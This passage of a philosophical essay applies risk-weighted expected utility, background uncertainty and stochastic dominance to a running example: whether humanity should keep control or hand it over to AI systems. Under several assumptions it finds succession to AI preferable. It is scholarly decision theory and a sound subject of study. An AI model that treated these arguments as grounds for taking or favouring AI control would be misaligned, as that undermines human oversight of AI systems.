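In the running example, a world's value depends only on what follows from keeping control or handing it over. But a total utilitarian counts every life, including any on distant planets and those of all the animals that have ever lived on Earth, and nobody knows how well those lives go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that the consequences of a choice technically describe the entire world, though authors often leave out what the choice won't alter. Leaving it out is harmless under expected utility, because the unaffected part adds the same amount to every option, but it can change the verdict under REU.

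### Adding the rest of the universe

Suppose the total value of everything the choice can't affect is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and B. Suppose also that this background is independent of how our own future turns out, and that the value of the whole world is the sum of the background's value and our future's value.

The chance that the background alone reaches some level t is 1 − t/B. If our future is certain to add v, the total reaches t whenever the background reaches t − v, so the chance rises by v/B. If our future is a gamble, the chance rises by the average of these amounts, which is the gamble's expected value divided by B. Away from the two ends of the range, a gamble with expected value μ therefore gives the same chance of reaching each level as a guaranteed μ:

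chance of reaching t = 1 − (t − μ)/B

The REU formula uses only these chances, so it gives the gamble and the guarantee the same score. At k = 2, the background alone scores B/3, which is the integral of (1 − t/B)² over the whole range. With our future included, the score is B/3 + μ. Another risk function would change the B/3 but still add μ.

The shape of the gamble matters near the ends of the range. At k = 2, this effect lowers the score by roughly the gamble's variance divided by B, so the penalty for risk shrinks as the background gets wider. The table includes these edge effects. Like the rest of the example, the widths are illustrations, not estimates.

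| Width of the background | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 2 | Lead at k = 2.585 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No background | Succession by 18 | Succession by 3 | Human control by 3.9 |
| 100 | Succession by 18 | Succession by 6.1 | Succession by 1.3 |
| 1,000 | Succession by 18 | Succession by 16.2 | Succession by 15.6 |
| 10,000 | Succession by 18 | Succession by 17.8 | Succession by 17.8 |

The verdict at Buchak's limit of 2.585 reverses even if the background value, meaning the value of everything elsewhere in the universe, varies by no more than the difference between an empty world and a flourishing one. This happens because our own future no longer determines a world's rank. A universe in which Earth ends up empty but other civilisations thrive ranks above one in which Earth flourishes and everyone else is miserable. The lowest-ranked worlds are those with a bad background, whatever happens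 on Earth, so it matters much less which of our own futures is the worst.

A wide background doesn't always help succession. If the modest future were worth 70 instead of 40, human control would have an expected utility of 66 and succession 60, and a wide background would bring every moderately cautious agent close to that result.

The same calculation undermines Pettigrew's case for extinction. If the background ranged evenly over 10^20 utiles, ten times the value of his long happy future, a donor with k = 1.5 would value the status quo at about 92,000 billion utiles instead of −1,085 billion, and so would want humanity to survive.

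The argument doesn't apply to a risk function that gives a fixed share δ of the weight to the worst possible outcome. All of this function's risk aversion comes from that extreme, which the derivation leaves out. If the background has a definite worst value, the worst total is that value plus the worst that could happen here. An agent with δ above 0.14 would then still reject succession because of a 2% chance of suffering, however widely the background value varies.

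### When every cautious agent must agree

Some backgrounds make one option stochastically dominate another, even if neither does when considered alone. Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) compares doing nothing with a gamble that has an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. Suppose the probability density of the background never changes by more than a factor of two over any interval three lives wide. Then, for every level of total value, the chance of gaining two lives moves more probability above that level than the chance of losing one moves below it, so the gamble dominates.

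In the running example, succession's advantage before any weighting is 2.5 times human control's, and the possible values span 100 points. Under his general condition, succession therefore dominates if the background density never changes by more than a factor of 2.5 over any stretch of 100 points. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and tails that thin out exponentially, meets this condition if its standard deviation is above about 154. Every agent with a strictly increasing risk function, however steep, would then prefer succession. If only succession carried a 2% chance of a suffering-filled world, a standard deviation above about 371 would be enough.

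*Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) shows that the background needs sufficiently thick tails, as well as enough width, to create dominance. If the background has a hard floor or the thin tails of a bell curve, human control remains more likely to avoid the very lowest totals, so an agent with a steep enough risk function would still choose it.

Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, prove a similar result about money. If a person's wealth already varies with a standard deviation of $200 and has thick enough tails, every rule that respects stochastic dominance requires them to accept a coin toss that wins $11 or loses $10. Yet Mu and colleagues cite a study of a US bank's clients, whose median wealth was above $10 million, in which 71% rejected a hypothetical toss to win $550 or lose $500. They conclude that theories can explain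 such choices only with narrow framing, in which people judge a gamble apart from their other risks.

Background uncertainty constrains choices about long shots less. Tarsney considers a gamble with a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two lives. Its expected value is positive if the smaller chance is above 25%. With a Laplace background that has a 95% chance of lying within 500 lives of zero, the gamble dominates doing nothing if that chance is above about 25.2%. If success would save 2,000 lives, the expected value is positive above 0.025%, but the gamble dominates only above about 0.3%. A cautious person can therefore still turn down some tiny chances of enormous gains without choosing a dominated option.

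### When caution survives

These results require uncertainty about the background to be wide compared with what is at stake. Tarsney suggests that uncertainty about the value of the whole Universe should span at least a billion lives. That is enough for a decision about a donation, but succession could affect far more lives, so the background would have to include other civilisations on a similar scale. If a hundred of them each face an independent gamble with the same odds as succession on Earth, succession here leads by about 17 points at k = 2. If nobody else exists, the background consists mostly of past life on Earth, and the original results may hold almost unchanged.

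The other civilisations' outcomes must also be independent of ours. This condition could easily fail if AI succession tends to go the same way everywhere. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI systems can be conscious, the answer is the same everywhere, and another civilisation has already handed control to AI. Its world is flourishing if AI systems can be conscious and empty if they can't, and the same would be true of ours if we handed over control.

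At k = 2, succession on Earth then gives a 60% chance of 200 and otherwise nothing, for a score of 72. Human control scores higher, at about 73.3, although succession would lead by 3 points if we were alone. Human control now serves as insurance, because it probably produces something good even if machines everywhere turn out to feel nothing. Its lead stays at 1.3 however many civilisations have made the same bet. Only a further, independent source of background value, one that varies widely compared with all those civilisations together, would remove that lead.

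The assumption that value is finite may be false. If the Universe contains infinitely many good lives, adding ours may not change the total. Tarsney says little about this, though he thinks infinite worlds are at least as much of a problem for expected utility as for his own approach.

Expected value can be undefined even when every possible world has finite value. To argue that the background is wide, Tarsney uses a cosmological prior on which the probability of a universe of volume V falls only as V^(−5/3), which is so slow that the expected volume is infinite. If the average life could be either good or bad, the expected total value is undefined. Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that the expected value of humanity's own future may also be undefined, in which case expected value can't compare any of our options.

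At k = 2, squaring shrinks the good tail enough to make it finite but leaves the bad tail infinite. Every option then scores minus infinity, so the rule still cannot rank them. Wilkinson describes a version of REU that treats values above and below zero separately, but expects supporters of the theory to find it ad hoc. That version would also make the choice of zero matter again. A simpler solution is to compare the options at each level of value and add up the differences, which can have a finite sum even when both scores are infinite.

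### Thoma and Weisberg's challenge

Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, use background uncertainty to challenge REU's best-known application, the Allais paradox. The usual explanation of the paradox is that people value the certainty of $1 million. But a person who takes the million may still fall ill or lose the money in a lawsuit, so it isn't a safe option. Under REU, we therefore have to treat a sum of money as a gamble over the lives it might lead to, just as we have to treat an AI-populated world of unknown value as a gamble over its possible values.

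Thoma and Weisberg do this by replacing each prize with a bell curve of how well the person's life might go. The curves for $0, $1 million and $5 million centre on utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and have a standard deviation of 0.2. At k = 2, the gamble now beats the "safe" million by 0.900 to 0.887, while the preference in the second Allais choice stays the same. REU therefore ranks the options in both choices as expected utility does and no longer explains the common pattern. They tried exponents from 1 to 10 and found none that recovers the pattern. Some exponents recover it with a standard deviation of 0.1, but the person would then have to be almost perfectly certain that life with the million will be better than the life they expected without it.

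Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, agrees that REU applies only to fully specified outcomes but disputes the bell curves. Money protects people from the worst outcomes, so she gives $1 million a curve that bunches near a high value, with a long tail of worse lives. She gives $0 the opposite shape. She also lowers the utility of $5 million to 1.3, and k = 2 then recovers the pattern with a spread that she puts at 0.17. But skewing a bell curve narrows it, and a curve with a scale of 0.17 and her chosen skew has a standard deviation of about 0.11, barely above the 0.1 that she agrees is implausibly small.

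Her second reply is that the Allais choices are thought experiments, which ask people to ignore complications and treat the prizes as valuable in themselves. REU captures people's reasoning if the choices they face are simple, and if the choices are complicated, people are misapplying reasoning that would be sound in a simpler case. She also points out that people show the same pattern when the prizes are grades or health. In Oliver's 2003 study of health outcomes, which Buchak cites, 14 of 38 subjects showed the pattern. Only seven of those 14 explained both choices. Two gave reasons that clearly fit her theory, and three more gave mixed reasons.

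This reply may well save REU as an account of what is reasonable in an idealised case, such as the running example without a background. But a government deciding on succession would face the version with a background. Thoma and Weisberg note that Buchak accepts that, on some plausible assumptions, people who follow REU choose almost alike to those who follow expected utility when both consider everything. They infer that expected utility is the better shortcut for everyday choices, but this inference is weaker for succession because the stakes may be as large as the background.

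### Ranking the difference one makes

An agent could instead rank options by the difference they make. If human control is the baseline, it scores 0 for certain. Succession's score is the value of the world it produces minus the value of the world human control would have produced. Anything the choice doesn't affect appears in both worlds and cancels out.

If the two results are independent, the example gives these differences:

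| Effect of choosing succession | Difference | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| An empty world replaces a flourishing human future | −100 | 4% |
| An empty world replaces a modest human future | −40 | 32% |
| Both options lead to equally good futures | 0 | 10% |
| A flourishing AI future replaces a modest human one | +60 | 48% |
| A flourishing AI future replaces an empty world | +100 | 6% |

The average difference is still 18 in succession's favour. But at k = 2 succession scores −10.7, so human control wins, as it does at any k above about 1.55. That threshold is 2.23 when we rank whole worlds without a background.

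The new baseline changes where the empty world ranks. It ranks last only if humans would otherwise have flourished, and it counts as no loss if humans would have left an empty world anyway. The score for human control also leaves out the risks of human control, because it compares the baseline with itself.

With succession as the baseline, human control scores −46.7 at k = 2, so succession wins. Someone who agrees with Sutton that succession is inevitable might prefer that baseline, while someone who sees it as a radical break would choose the other. A risk-averse agent could therefore reach either verdict with the same probabilities and values.

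Philosophers have objected that the desire to make a difference can conflict with wanting things to go well. Suppose a second form of human control had the same probabilities as the first, but every future was worth 10 points more, and the two forms' outcomes were independent. The second form stochastically dominates the first. Yet at k = 2, an agent who ranks differences gives it a score of −5.4 and rejects it, because it might turn out badly when the first would have turned out well.

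The desire can also be collectively self-defeating. If a hundred independent societies faced the choice in the table, each with k = 2 and human control as its baseline, all of them would refuse succession. If they all accepted instead, the total would be higher with a probability above 99.9%. This assumes their results are independent, an assumption that again fails if AI consciousness is the same everywhere.

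### Whether distant lives should matter

Whole-world REU implies that a decision about who runs the Earth should depend on how dinosaurs fared or whether anyone is happy in another galaxy, which seems absurd. At k = 2.585, a person who is certain that nothing else of value exists chooses human control. If they come to believe that the Universe may contain vast civilisations of unknown welfare, they switch to succession, although their choice can't help or harm those civilisations.

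One reply is that only uncertainty about the distant lives affects the choice, since adding a known amount of value to every outcome changes nothing. This makes the implication more precise but hardly less strange, because learning how those lives go would make the person more cautious about Earth, whether the news was good or bad.

Tarsney admits that the dependence looks implausible at first, but thinks the case for stochastic dominance is much stronger than such intuitions. However good an outcome the dominated option might produce, the other option is at least as likely to produce one that good. This argument is hard to reject for someone who cares about the total value of the world. If succession has a better chance of reaching any given total, choosing human control out of caution doesn't make a bad total less likely.

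One reply is to compare only the part of the world a choice can influence, as some moral views Wilkinson mentions do. Past lives and unreachable galaxies are then left out of the comparison, and the verdicts of the running example return. This also avoids having to choose a baseline, since we still rank the futures themselves and not their distance from what would have happened. But succession complicates the boundary, because AI systems might reach places that humans never would, and any lives already there would then become part of the decision.

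Expected utility avoids the objection because succession leads by 18 points whatever the background, as long as the expected values are finite. Anyone convinced that distant lives are irrelevant therefore has some reason to give up risk aversion about total value, as well as a reason to consider only the part of the world they can affect.
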